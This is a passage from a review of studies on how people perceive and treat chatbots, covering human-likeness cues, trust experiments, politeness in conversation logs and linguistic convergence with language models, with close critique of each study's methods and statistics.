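| Intelligence | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 5.5% |
| Consciousness | under 0.5% |

A mention could count for or against the chatbot, so the figure for speed includes people who thought the replies came too quickly for a human.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that people judge a chatbot's human-likeness by how it writes and responds, not by whether it seems to have an inner life. This result is partly due to how the question was asked. People who have to name something specific will name something they can observe, and nobody can observe consciousness, so their not mentioning it doesn't show that they think the chatbot lacks it. But the contrast with the 75% suggests that rating scales can draw out opinions people would not have volunteered.

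The percentages are also rough, because another language model sorted the answers into 38 categories and the two researchers who checked a sample often disagreed. Their average kappa was 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Sorting errors could change the order of the most common answers, but they are very unlikely to explain the gap between 32% and under 0.5%. The answers fit Lombard and Xu's view that the ability to respond matters more than details of wording.

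### More humanlike versions of one chatbot

In the second study, the researchers recruited 2,400 people in six countries and separately varied how humanlike a chatbot's presentation was and how sociable it was. The humanlike version had a name such as Alex and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The machinelike version had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a steady, neutral tone. The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the unsociable version kept to facts and the task.

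People whose chatbot had both humanlike presentation and sociability cues rated it 0.386 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than people whose chatbot had neither (95% interval 0.25 to 0.52). Presentation cues alone added 0.204 points and sociability cues alone added 0.181. These add up to almost exactly the combined effect, so neither set seems to strengthen the other. The cues did not make the chatbot seem more competent, intelligent or conscious.

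The cues did increase engagement. People sent more messages to the most humanlike version than to the least humanlike one (d = 0.25). Part of this effect came from the design, because the sociable version asked more questions and people tend to answer them. Answering is a kind of social response, but it doesn't show that people enjoyed the conversation more. The chatbot also wrote more in the humanlike conditions, and the researchers suspect that longer messages from each side encouraged longer messages from the other.

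The researchers measured trust through behaviour, using a trust game. The player starts with 100 points, which are worth real money, and sends any number of them to the chatbot. The researchers triple the points sent, and the chatbot then decides how many to return. If a player sends 50 points, the chatbot receives 150. The player ends up with 125 if it returns half, but only the 50 they kept if it returns nothing. Sending points is therefore a bet on the chatbot's generosity. This is arguably closer to reliance than to trust, because it is a choice rather than an attitude.

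People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (d = 0.002). A non-significant difference can mean that an experiment was too small, so the researchers ran an equivalence test. They first chose d = 0.2 as the smallest effect that would matter, and two tests then ruled out both an increase and a decrease that large. With about 600 people per version, the 90% confidence interval for d runs from about −0.09 to 0.10.

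However, the game may have been a poor test of trust, because the researchers told players that the chatbot aimed to maximise its own points. In a single-round game, a partner with that aim keeps everything, so the sensible choice is to send nothing. The result shows that a name, some emojis and a warm manner did not outweigh an explicit warning, but it is less informative about users who don't know a chatbot's aims. Still, the cues didn't significantly raise the trust people reported in the questionnaire either, which makes the result more convincing.

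The study has other limits. A chat about food gives people little reason to trust or distrust anyone, so the results may not apply to medical or financial advice. All conversations were in text. Every version ran on the same fluent model, so even the least humanlike one took turns and gave relevant answers. Because the chatbot already had the cues people notice most, the experiment can't show how people would treat a machine with almost none. The researchers wrote an analysis plan in advance, but an upload error kept them from registering it before they collected the data.

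### Differences between countries

In the first study, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot's human-likeness 3.98 out of 5 on average, while people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea rated it 3.29. Some of this gap may arise because people in some countries choose extreme answers more readily than people in others. Ratings rose with age until roughly the late forties and then fell. They did not differ detectably between frequent and infrequent users of AI, which is mild evidence against the idea that chatbots seem human only while they are new.

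The second study produced opposite patterns in Brazil and Japan. Humanlike cues made people in Brazil more engaged, keener to use the chatbot again, and more likely to see it as a potential friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, the humanlike presentation without the sociable manner made people less keen to use the chatbot again, less likely to see it as a friend and less trusting.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users expect more of humanlike machines because they are familiar with them. A simpler possibility is that the chatbot was too informal. Japanese grammar marks a speaker's level of formality, and slang and emojis from a stranger may seem rude. If so, the Japanese participants were applying a social rule to the chatbot, as CASA predicts, even though they liked it less. The combined cues also did not make the chatbot seem significantly more human in Japan,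 so seeming too human probably had little to do with its bad reception.

These national results are weak evidence. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.4 or more. The researchers estimated the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries, and chance alone would make about five of those 108 estimates statistically significant. They call these comparisons exploratory and warn against firm conclusions about any one country. In their abstract, however, they describe the cues as reliably making the chatbot seem more human in every country, although the combined version had a significant effect only in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

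### "I", a name and a photograph

Changing many cues at once can show their combined effect, but not which cues caused it. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) describes an early attempt to test the effect of the word "I" on its own. In an online experiment, 2,165 Americans clicked on 20 ready-made questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. A simulated language model then displayed scripted answers beginning with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

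The word "I" did not make the system seem more human or more trustworthy overall. It made answers about medications seem more accurate and less risky, but had the reverse effect on answers about careers. The researchers suggest that "I" may sound like an expert when the topic is medications and like someone giving an opinion when it is careers. That is possible, but they thought of it after seeing the results. The test was very weak, because readers could easily skip a single word in a repeated opening line. A chatbot that uses "I" throughout a conversation might have a larger effect.

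Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, varied three other cues independently. They had 1,256 people, nearly all in the United States, ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, was called "David" or "bot#156", and communicated in a human or machinelike style. The human style included small talk, a friendly tone and dots that appeared while the adviser was "thinking".

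On a seven-point scale, the human communication style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points and the photograph raised it by 0.20, a borderline significant effect. The name made no difference (0.007 points). An adviser that had a name and a photograph but communicated like a machine seemed slightly less human than the fully machinelike one.

None of the three cues significantly affected trust, but people who saw the adviser as more human trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for trust based on warmth and goodwill. The participants in *Believing Anthropomorphism* showed the same pattern. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, also describes mixed or absent effects on trust in experiments that varied humanlike cues, but a positive link in a survey of people who already used virtual assistants.

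Reani and colleagues interpret this to mean that cues build trust indirectly, by making the adviser seem more human. The correlation could also arise because people who like an adviser rate it highly on everything. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because even if seeming human does cause trust, the expected effect is too small to detect reliably. The human style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.18 standard deviations. Multiplied by the correlation of 0.39, that gives an expected rise of about 0.07 standard deviations in trust in the adviser's competence. An experiment of this size would detect that rise only about a quarter of the time.

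### Speech compared with text

Half of the participants in *Believing Anthropomorphism* also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud. They rated the system as more human and its answers as more accurate than the other participants did, although the answers were identical. They did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were no less likely to say they would check the answers elsewhere.

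The voice may have had this effect because it repeated the text, rather than because it seemed human. People in the speech condition both read and heard each answer, and repetition can make information more believable. A group that heard an obviously mechanical voice read the same text would have helped separate the two explanations.

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, reanalysed answers from 1,485 of these participants. The voice had about the same effect in every generation, from 18-year-olds to people in their seventies. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, saw the system as least human and trusted it least, which fits the lower ratings from young adults in the ten-country study. A single survey can't show whether people outgrow this scepticism or whether it is specific to a generation that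 grew up with the internet.

In *Talking body* (2024), Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues showed people videos of a smart speaker or a humanoid robot that spoke in one of four voices, some more human than others. Both the body and the voice affected how human the machine seemed, but neither significantly affected trust. The participants only watched someone else's conversation, so they had little at stake.

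Engagement is harder to compare between speech and text because people use more words when they speak than when they type. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Modi Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI opponent. Students who spoke used more words, repeated themselves more and covered a wider range of ideas than students who typed. Judged by message length, the speakers would seem more engaged, but they might have said just as much to a human opponent. The range of ideas is a better sign that the students were exploring the topic, although speaking may encourage this with a human opponent too.

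The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from an experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform where a voice chatbot offers drivers jobs. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly varied whether the chatbot identified itself as a machine and whether it had humanlike features such as interjections. Disclosure lowered the drivers' response rate by about 11%, while the humanlike features raised it. Drivers had money at stake and were not trying to please a researcher, so this is stronger evidence of engagement than extra messages in a survey. But a driver who hears "um" may conclude that a human dispatcher is calling. If that is why more drivers responded, the experiment shows that drivers respond more when they think the caller is human, which does not support the Media Equation.

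### Warmth and competence

Unlike a name or a voice, which is easy to add or remove, warmth varies by degree. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, mostly young adults, talk to a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half the participants, the researchers instructed the model to display minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. For the rest, they varied cognitive empathy (working out what the user was feeling) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling) in the same way. Each person tried every combination twice and then rated it on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the ratings rose between the minimal and maximal levels.

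| Quality | Seems human | Trust | Usefulness | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Competence | no clear effect | 2.31 | 3.02 | 0.41 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | no clear effect | no clear effect | 0.27 |

This is the clearest evidence that seeming human and earning trust are different. Competence greatly increased trust without making the chatbot seem more human, while affective empathy made it seem more human without increasing trust. The chatbot also seemed more human when people discussed relationships or their lifestyle with it than when they discussed biology or history, but they trusted it about equally.

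Warmth increased trust in this study, whereas the sociable manner in the six-country study did not. The levels of warmth may explain the difference. Nearly all of the gain in trust came between minimal and medium warmth, with no detectable gain from medium to maximal. The minimally warm chatbot may have seemed curt, while the unsociable version in the six-country study was merely factual. Removing ordinary courtesy may therefore reduce trust in a chatbot, while making a courteous chatbot warmer adds little.

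The design may also have exaggerated the effects, because each participant saw cold and warm versions one after another and could easily have guessed what the researchers were varying. Participants in the six-country study saw only one version. Kadambi and colleagues found no significant effect of competence on human-likeness, either alone or in combination with warmth, so their tests do not support their claim that friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human.

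Warmth may matter more when users are worried. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* describes experiments in which empathic language made medical chatbots seem warmer, which increased people's trust in them and intention to use them. The benefit depended on whether the empathy seemed authentic. The six-country study used everyday conversations, so it would not have revealed such an effect.

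### Personality and donations

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's personality affects what people do. In the study, 360 people in the European Union and the United Kingdom each talked for three minutes to a chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had one of eight personalities, each combining optimism or pessimism, authority or submissiveness, and emotional or rational appeals. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

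Donations did not differ significantly between the eight personalities (p = 0.07). Pessimistic chatbots clearly lowered people's mood, and people trusted them slightly less and thought them less competent. Even so, people donated slightly more to these chatbots than to the optimistic ones, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

A correlation between people's ratings of a chatbot and their behavior can mislead designers. Across individuals, each extra point of trust went with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. Pessimism lowered trust by 0.22 points and perceived competence by 0.37. By those figures, the pessimistic chatbots should have collected about €0.55 less per person, but they collected at least as much.

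The likely reason is that the chatbots differed in more than personality. The researchers told the pessimistic ones to focus on loss and death and never to mention hope, so their users heard a sadder story about the animals. That story may have led people to donate despite the chatbot's personality. In the Stanford study of dominant and submissive computers, by contrast, both computers gave the same information.

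Some of the personalities were also hard to recognise. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% correctly identified whether a chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, but only 59% identified whether it was authoritative or submissive. Fewer than a quarter recognised the optimistic, submissive chatbots as submissive. We can therefore learn little about authority from the experiment. The money was also virtual, so being generous cost participants nothing.

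### Following a chatbot's advice

Few of these experiments measured reliance in the usual sense, which is acting on what a chatbot recommends. Donating to a charity is a response to persuasion. *Tailored to you* (2026) tested memory, a cue that the other experiments left out. After using a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, people were slightly more likely to accept plausible suggestions from the AI than people who had used one without memory (d = 0.17). They may have felt that the chatbot knew them. But a chatbot that remembers a user can also make more suitable suggestions, which are sensible to accept whether or not it seems human.

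In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 520 people discussed subjective personal questions with a language model. Half knew it was an AI, and for the other half it posed as a human. Both groups changed their decisions by similar amounts and rated their partner about equally trustworthy. With about 260 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small difference. But if appearing to be human gives a chatbot no large advantage, using emoji and a friendly tone probably won't either.

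Cues about evidence may affect reliance more than social cues do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* describes experiments in which expressions of uncertainty changed how much people relied on a language model, and citations increased trust even when they gave the answer little support.

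## Politeness and conversational habits towards chatbots

In a December 2024 survey by the publisher Future, most respondents said they were polite to chatbots, according to the news outlet EnterpriseAM. But courtesy appears much rarer in logs of real conversations. Logs have an advantage over most experiments because people wrote the messages for their own purposes, not for a researcher.

### Courtesy in conversation logs

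In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how people address Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in 249,831 conversations that free and paying users had on its website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. A language model gave each conversation one of five labels.

| Label | How the user addresses Claude | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rude | Dismissive, condescending or hostile | 0.9% |
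| Blunt | Terse commands or bare requests, with no softening and no acknowledgement of the replies | 81.5% |
| Neutral | Matter-of-fact, without the usual markers of politeness | 11.6% |
| Polite | "Please", "thank you", hedged requests or appreciation | 5.6% |
| Deferential | Excessive politeness, apology or hedging | 0.4% |

"Summarise this article" would count as blunt, so the label sounds harsher than it is. Blunt and neutral conversations are also hard to tell apart, since users in both categories leave out politeness markers. It is safer to combine the two and report that about 93% of conversations were neither courteous nor rude.

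The labels are uncertain. The researchers could not read the conversations for privacy reasons, so they tested their instructions for each kind of classification on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. The model's labels initially matched their own only 56% of the time, and they rewrote the instructions until all ten matched. Even without such rewriting, a classifier that is right 75% of the time has a 6% chance of labeling all ten correctly. And if courtesy is as rare in WildChat as on Claude's website, the ten had about an even chance of including no polite conversation.

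The survey and the logs may both be accurate, because the survey results are shares of people, while the log results are shares of conversations. If two-thirds of users were polite in one conversation out of eleven, about 6% of conversations would be polite, and all of those users could truthfully say they are sometimes polite to chatbots. Survey respondents may also want to seem well-mannered. Shao and colleagues could not follow individual users, so their data cannot show whether a few people are always polite or many are polite occasionally.

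The study also has no comparison with messages sent to people. People who message a colleague twenty times a day drop "please" too, so the low figure doesn't show that users are curter with Claude than with a human assistant.

Shao and colleagues found some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, in 49.7% of conversations, but users were rude in fewer than 1%. They may have been following a social rule against abusing a helper, or they may not have cared enough to get angry. Some users tried to overcome Claude's refusals with urgency, emotional appeals and social pressure. People use these tactics to persuade other people, although users may have learned that they also work on language models.

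### Messages to human agents and to chatbots

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025), who work at Amazon, compared messages that customers sent to human agents with those sent to a chatbot running on a language model. Another language model rated each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

Messages to human agents scored on average 14.5% higher for politeness than messages to the chatbot, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for vocabulary. The messages did not differ detectably in how informative, clear or emotional they were. Customers seem to have given the chatbot just as much information but worded it less carefully.

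The 14.5% is a difference in average politeness scores, not in the number of polite customers. If messages to the chatbot averaged 2.0, for example, those to human agents would average about 2.3. Zhang and Yu published only relative differences, to protect customers' privacy, so readers can't tell whether customers were fairly polite to the chatbot or hardly polite at all. The company also didn't randomly assign customers to a human or a chatbot, and those who reached a human may have had different problems.

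Zhang and Yu suggest that customers regard a chatbot as less socially sensitive than a person. If so, people apply the rule of politeness less strictly to chatbots than to each other, much as Zhou and colleagues found for generosity.

### How courtesy fades

In *Mind your manners*, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) had 1,684 people complete a series of typed tasks with a chatbot and measured their politeness using linguistic markers. People became less polite as the session went on, apart from a brief recovery at the start of a second task.

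The researchers also randomly varied the chatbot's icon. Some people saw a human face, some a robot and some no icon. Those who saw a humanlike icon stayed polite for longer. This is good evidence that a social cue can affect how people behave towards a chatbot, not just how they rate it, because users can't judge from a face how well the chatbot works.

Politeness faded faster with the chatbot than in an existing set of conversations between people. That comparison is weaker than the one between icons, because the two sets of conversations differ in more ways than who the partner was. Politeness recovered at the second task, which suggests that some of the decline comes from the structure of a conversation. Greetings and "please" belong at the start of a request, and later messages often just add details.

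If Heyselaar's novelty explanation is right, daily users should be less polite than others. When Lazebnik and colleagues adjusted for other differences, they found that daily users were slightly more polite. Daily users were less polite before the adjustment, but age may explain this, since younger people were less polite. The adjusted result is mild evidence against the novelty explanation, although people who like chatbots may both use them more and treat them more politely.

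Averages also hide differences in how polite individuals are. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) analysed 30 conversations in which people followed a recipe with the help of a text-based assistant, operated behind the scenes by a person. Sixteen users were "hyper-efficient" and mostly typed commands such as "next". Six asked many questions and occasionally thanked the assistant. Seven thanked it fairly regularly and answered its apologies with phrases such as "no worries".

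The remaining user thanked the assistant, praised it and apologised to it, but never wrote "please". Counting only that word would have missed the most courteous person in the study. However, Elsweiler and colleagues grouped users by the total number of times they did each thing, so talkative users could seem more polite than quiet ones.

Courtesy has also declined, at least in conversations that people choose to share. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, compared 1,000 English messages to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share of requests with a marker of politeness fell from 16.2% to 10.9%, a statistically significant drop. Both figures are higher than the 6% for Claude, even though that figure covers whole conversations, which offer more opportunities for a "thank you" than single messages do. The studies probably differ in their users and in what they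 counted as polite.

The decline could have happened without anyone becoming less polite. ChatGPT gained many users in those two years, and the newcomers may have been blunter from the start. People may also have become briefer in general, which leaves little room for "please". Šekrst and Karlić found that the share of tasks in which the user never named the action rose from 37.1% to 52.0%. For example, someone who once typed "translate this to English" can now type "to English" and rely on the earlier messages.

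Brief, less courteous messages do not necessarily mean that people see a chatbot as less of a social partner. Users who write this way could be treating it more like a search box, but people also leave more unsaid with a close colleague than with a stranger.

### Reasons for saying thank you

In the Future survey, 82% of respondents, presumably counting only those who said they were polite, said they did so simply because it felt polite, according to EnterpriseAM. The other 18% said they feared that AI might one day hold them to account for their manners. Šekrst and Karlić mention habit and "futuristic caution" as possible motives for politeness. They also quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that such courtesies cost the company tens of millions a year but are "money well spent".

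The 82% answer restates the behaviour more than it explains it. Someone who types "thanks" without thinking could give it, and so could someone who values being courteous in any company. The innovation theorist John Nosta holds the second view, telling the magazine Dazed that being nice to AI sets the tone for how he wants to engage with it. The 18% answer is about what future machines might do, so people can give it without believing that today's chatbots have feelings. Some respondents may have been joking. People are also often poor judges of why they do things.

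People may also be polite to get better answers. Elsweiler and colleagues simulated 18,000 cooking conversations in which one language model played the user and another the assistant. Simulated users who sought engagement received replies up to 90% longer than hyper-efficient users, with up to 38% more pieces of information, though the information was less concentrated. But this style consists largely of asking questions, so the gain may not come from courtesy. Rude requests also produced wordy replies, with up to 48% fewer pieces of information per unit of energy than polite requests.

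Being polite to a chatbot to get a better answer is a technique, much like choosing good search terms. A "thank you" typed just before closing the window is better evidence of a social habit, but the published logs do not include a separate count of such thanks.

### Borrowing the chatbot's words

People can easily choose whether to write "please", but they have much less control over linguistic convergence, the tendency to adopt a conversation partner's word choices and style. Researchers often measure convergence with function words, such as "the", "not", "in" and "you", because people use them constantly and rarely notice them.

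Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, applied a measure that the computer scientists Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lillian Lee had developed for conversations between people:

Convergence = P(user uses a feature, given that the model just did) − P(user uses the feature)

Suppose a user replies to 100 messages from a chatbot, and 30 of the replies contain a negation such as "not". The chatbot uses a negation in 40 of its messages, and the user replies with a negation to 16 of those. The probability that the user uses a negation after the chatbot does is therefore 0.40, compared with 0.30 overall. The convergence score is the difference, 0.10. A score of zero would mean that the chatbot's wording made no difference, and a negative score would mean that the user was less likely to use a negation after the chatbot did.

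Blevins used up to 5,000 WildChat conversations in each of eight languages, all with older versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). The table shows the English results alongside those for two sets of human conversations, one about everyday matters and one about technical problems with the Ubuntu operating system.

| Speaker | Function words | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | .035 | .141 |
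| People in everyday conversations | .036 | .132 |
| People asking for technical help | .022 | .104 |
| People giving technical help | .020 | .103 |
| ChatGPT | .068 | .442 |

On average, users were 3.5 percentage points more likely than usual to use a class of function word if ChatGPT had just used it. That is within the range for people talking to one another (2.0 to 3.6 points). Blevins concludes that people accommodate language models the same way they accommodate other people. ChatGPT converged about twice as much as its users on function words and three times as much on nouns. It also converged more than its users in the other seven languages, for which Blevins had no comparison with conversations between people.

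Similar scores don't necessarily mean that people are equally responsive, because the score also depends on how often the partner uses the feature. With a little algebra, it becomes:

Convergence = P(model does not use the feature) × [P(user uses it after the model does) − P(user uses it after the model does not)]

In the example, the user wrote a negation in 40% of replies to chatbot messages that contained one and in 23% of replies to messages that did not (14 out of 60). The difference is about 0.17, and multiplying it by 0.6, the share of chatbot messages without a negation, gives a score of 0.10. If the chatbot had used a negation in 90 of its 100 messages and the difference had stayed the same, the score would have been only 0.017.

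This matters because ChatGPT's replies are long. Going by Blevins's totals, a user's message and ChatGPT's reply together averaged about 430 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 30 to 40 for a pair of messages between people. A long reply nearly always contains "the" and "in", which pushes users' scores towards zero. Users may therefore follow ChatGPT's wording more closely than their scores suggest. The difference in length may also exaggerate the gap between ChatGPT's scores and its users' scores, because users' shorter messages leave more room for ChatGPT's scores to rise.

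Some of the convergence may also come from the topic. When a user and a chatbot discuss a broken program, both will write "function" and "not", even if neither adapts to the other.

### Convergence over a conversation

Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, tried to separate adaptation from the general style of chatbot conversations. In 1,319 longer English conversations with GPT-4o, they compared each user message with the reply just before it and with a random reply from someone else's conversation. They measured similarity by how often messages used each of ten classes of function words. Users' messages were more similar to their own chatbot's reply than to the random one by 0.037. The gap for GPT-4o was 0.068, so the chatbot adapted more than the user by this measure too.

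GPT-4o and the users also adapted at different times. GPT-4o's gap was widest in its first reply (0.171), then dropped and stayed lower. The users' gap started small and grew by about 0.004 with each message. Blevins, by contrast, found no consistent change over a conversation. Both results can be right, because a user who adapts to each message to the same degree may still become more similar to the chatbot over time.

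The growth was limited to two classes of words, those like "I" and those like "you". It was absent from conversations about programming and strongest in a mixed group that included translation, brainstorming and role-play. In role-play, both sides may write more lines with "I" and "you" as a scene develops, which would make their messages more alike without any change in how the user addresses the chatbot. The average growth was also small, and similarity rose in only 50.2% of conversations.

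Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, seem at first to contradict both studies. They compared 15,881 ChatGPT conversations with 10,784 conversations between people, using an overall score for how similar successive messages were in vocabulary, function words, markers of rapport and emotional tone. Similarity fell early in both sets, then levelled off between people but kept falling with ChatGPT.

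However, the separate results show that most of the decline was on ChatGPT's side. Users' matching of function words did not fall (r = .003, where zero means no trend), and their matching of rapport markers, such as "please", thanks and apologies, fell very slightly (r = −.036). Vocabulary overlap is hard to compare between the two sets because ChatGPT wrote far more than the human partners did.

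The studies suggest, though only indirectly, that courtesy fades while coordination of function words persists. Lazebnik and colleagues measured courtesy and Blevins measured convergence, but in different groups of people. Mitiaeva and Xiao measured how far speakers matched their partners' courtesy and function words in the same conversations, but matching a partner's courtesy is not the same as being courteous. They also found a similar pattern for one of the two speakers in conversations between people, so the pattern may have little to do with machines.

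### Social accommodation or priming

Convergence is a social response if people do it to get on with their conversation partner. According to Communication Accommodation Theory, which the psychologist Howard Giles began to develop in the 1970s, speakers move towards the style of people they want to be close to and away from the style of those they want to keep at a distance. But convergence can also come from priming, because people find it easier to produce a word or construction they have just read, whoever wrote it.

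Chen and colleagues argue that simple priming doesn't explain why users increasingly matched GPT-4o's use of "I" and "you" over a conversation. Users also read plenty of articles and prepositions in its replies, so priming should have increased their matching of those words too. The researchers concede that priming might be stronger for socially important words. Their argument also applies only to the growth in matching, while most of the similarity was present from early on and was concentrated in prepositions and articles.

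People may also copy a partner's language to be understood. Chen and colleagues describe a 2010 study in which Holly Branigan and others found that people copied a computer's sentence structure more than a human partner's. Branigan's team thought people did this because they expected the computer to be less capable. If so, people should copy less as machines become more fluent, until they copy a chatbot about as much as they copy a person.

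Blevins suggests that how people converse with a bot depends on its fluency. An earlier study found that people adapted differently to bots than to other people, but those bots often wrote incoherent replies. Once a machine's language is good enough, the unconscious processes of conversation may work as they do with a human partner.

The similar rates for ChatGPT and human partners fit all of these explanations, but priming seems the most likely. Users who rarely write "please" or "thank you" do not seem to seek a chatbot's approval, so they probably do not adjust their prepositions to gain it. If priming is responsible, convergence is a response to language rather than to a social actor, and it adds little support to the Media Equation.

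Researchers could test whether priming alone explains why people converge on a chatbot's language. They could present the same sentences to one group as a chatbot's replies and to another as extracts from a manual, then ask both groups to write on the same subject. If priming is the only cause, both groups should converge equally on the language they read. If the chatbot group converged more, having a conversation partner would matter too.

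### Expecting a chatbot to understand

People also assume that others share their knowledge. In the psychologist Boaz Keysar's experiments, participants read about a man who went to a restaurant that a colleague had recommended, had a bad meal, and then praised it sarcastically. Participants tended to think that the colleague would detect the sarcasm, even though only they and the man knew the meal had been bad. Keysar called this the illusory transparency of intention.

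Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, tested whether people make the same mistake about a chatbot. They showed 327 students in German-speaking countries videos of conversations with ChatGPT's voice function. In one conversation, a chatbot tells a student called Hannah that the cafeteria will be open for another 30 minutes. She gets her lunch in one version and finds the doors locked in the other. In both versions she then replies, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria", in the same neutral tone.

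The chatbot had no way of knowing what Hannah found. Yet across six such stories, participants said the chatbot would take the remark as sarcastic in 35.8% of answers when events had gone badly, compared with 1.4% when they had gone well. Participants' experience with chatbots made no detectable difference.

The study had no group that judged a human listener, so it cannot show whether people make this mistake more or less often with a chatbot than with a person. Petrasch and Jucks consider the result evidence that people relate to chatbots socially, because nobody would expect an inanimate object to notice sarcasm. But people can also type a vague query into a search engine and expect it to know what they mean, so to make this mistake they need only think of a chatbot as something that interprets language.

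Participants also did not expect the chatbot to respond quite like a person who had noticed the sarcasm. When they chose its next reply after a bad outcome, they picked an apology or a similarly fitting answer only 17.7% of the time. Otherwise they picked a cheerful one, such as a wish that Hannah would enjoy her meal. Some apparently thought the chatbot would detect the sarcasm but reply cheerfully anyway, which suggests that they combined an assumption about human listeners with what they had learned about chatbots.

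## Similarity, flattery and self-disclosure with chatbots

People may borrow a chatbot's words simply because they have just read them, but that does not explain several other effects from the Stanford laboratory. People preferred a computer whose personality matched their own, liked one that flattered them, confided in one that had disclosed something first, and judged one by the gender of its voice. Language models make these effects easier to test because they can keep up a personality in open conversation and praise something the user has just written.

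### Chatbots that resemble their users

*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on similarity. In each, 100 people had a written conversation with two versions of a language model, then rated how close they felt to each version. They answered six questions, such as whether they felt similar to the chatbot and understood by it, which gave a closeness score from −2 to +2. The analyses included 89, 97 and 100 participants, respectively.

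In the first experiment, GPT-4 wrote like an anxious person in one conversation and a calm person in the other. On average, people felt closer to the calm version (0.61 versus −0.20). The more anxious people were, the closer they felt to the anxious version (a rank correlation of 0.30). Their anxiety made no detectable difference to how they felt about the calm one. Anxious people therefore disliked the anxious chatbot less than others did, but this doesn't mean they preferred it to the calm one.

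The direct test of similarity is whether anxiety predicted the gap between a person's two scores. Castiello and colleagues report a modest correlation of 0.22, although the p-value and effect size they give with it (d = 0.57) correspond to about 0.27, which is also modest.

The second experiment compared an extroverted version with an introverted one, and as in the first, only half of the expected pattern appeared. More extroverted people felt closer to the extroverted version (0.28), but introverts felt no closer to the introverted version than extroverts did (0.02). Extroversion correlated with the gap between the two closeness scores at 0.21 (d = 0.44).

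In the third experiment, participants completed a questionnaire on five broad personality traits. GPT-4.1 then imitated either the participant's whole profile or its exact opposite. People felt closer to the version that matched them (d = 0.57), and 64% gave it the higher score. The researchers had registered this prediction in advance.

This looks like the strongest of the three results, but the two versions also differed in how pleasant they were, because the opposite of a kind, calm person is an unkind, nervous one. Another language model classified many more of the matching versions' messages as positive (d = 1.0) and fewer as negative (d = 0.74), compared with the opposite versions. Agreeable people also preferred their match more strongly, as would be expected if nearly everyone liked agreeable chatbots. Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth alone makes people feel closer to a chatbot.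 To separate the effect of similarity from that of pleasantness, researchers could compare each person's own profile with that of an equally agreeable stranger.

Participants' messages tended to follow the chatbot's tone. They wrote more negative messages to the anxious version than to the calm one (d = 0.50), and this difference was larger for anxious people. In the third experiment, they wrote fewer negative messages to the version that matched them than to the opposite version (d = 0.51), and slightly more positive ones (d = 0.28). In the second experiment, participants' tone did not differ detectably between versions, although the extroverted chatbot was far more positive than the introverted one.

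Castiello and colleagues treat this matching of tone as an implicit sign of closeness, but participants matched the anxious chatbot's negative tone even though they generally felt less close to it. People probably reply to a message about worries by writing about worries, whoever sent it.

The instructions may also have encouraged a social response. In the first two experiments, and apparently in the third, the researchers told participants that the aim was to find out whether they would get along with the AI "if it were a real person". Participants knew they were talking to a machine but had been given a reason to treat it as a character. Readers can say which of two characters in a novel is more like them without responding to either mindlessly. The results therefore fit Clark and Fischer's idea of knowing pretence at least as well as the Media Equation.

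A larger experiment did not find that people preferred a chatbot with a similar personality. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in the United Kingdom talk with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich. They randomly instructed the model to be extroverted or introverted, and to argue for or against a proposal on that topic.

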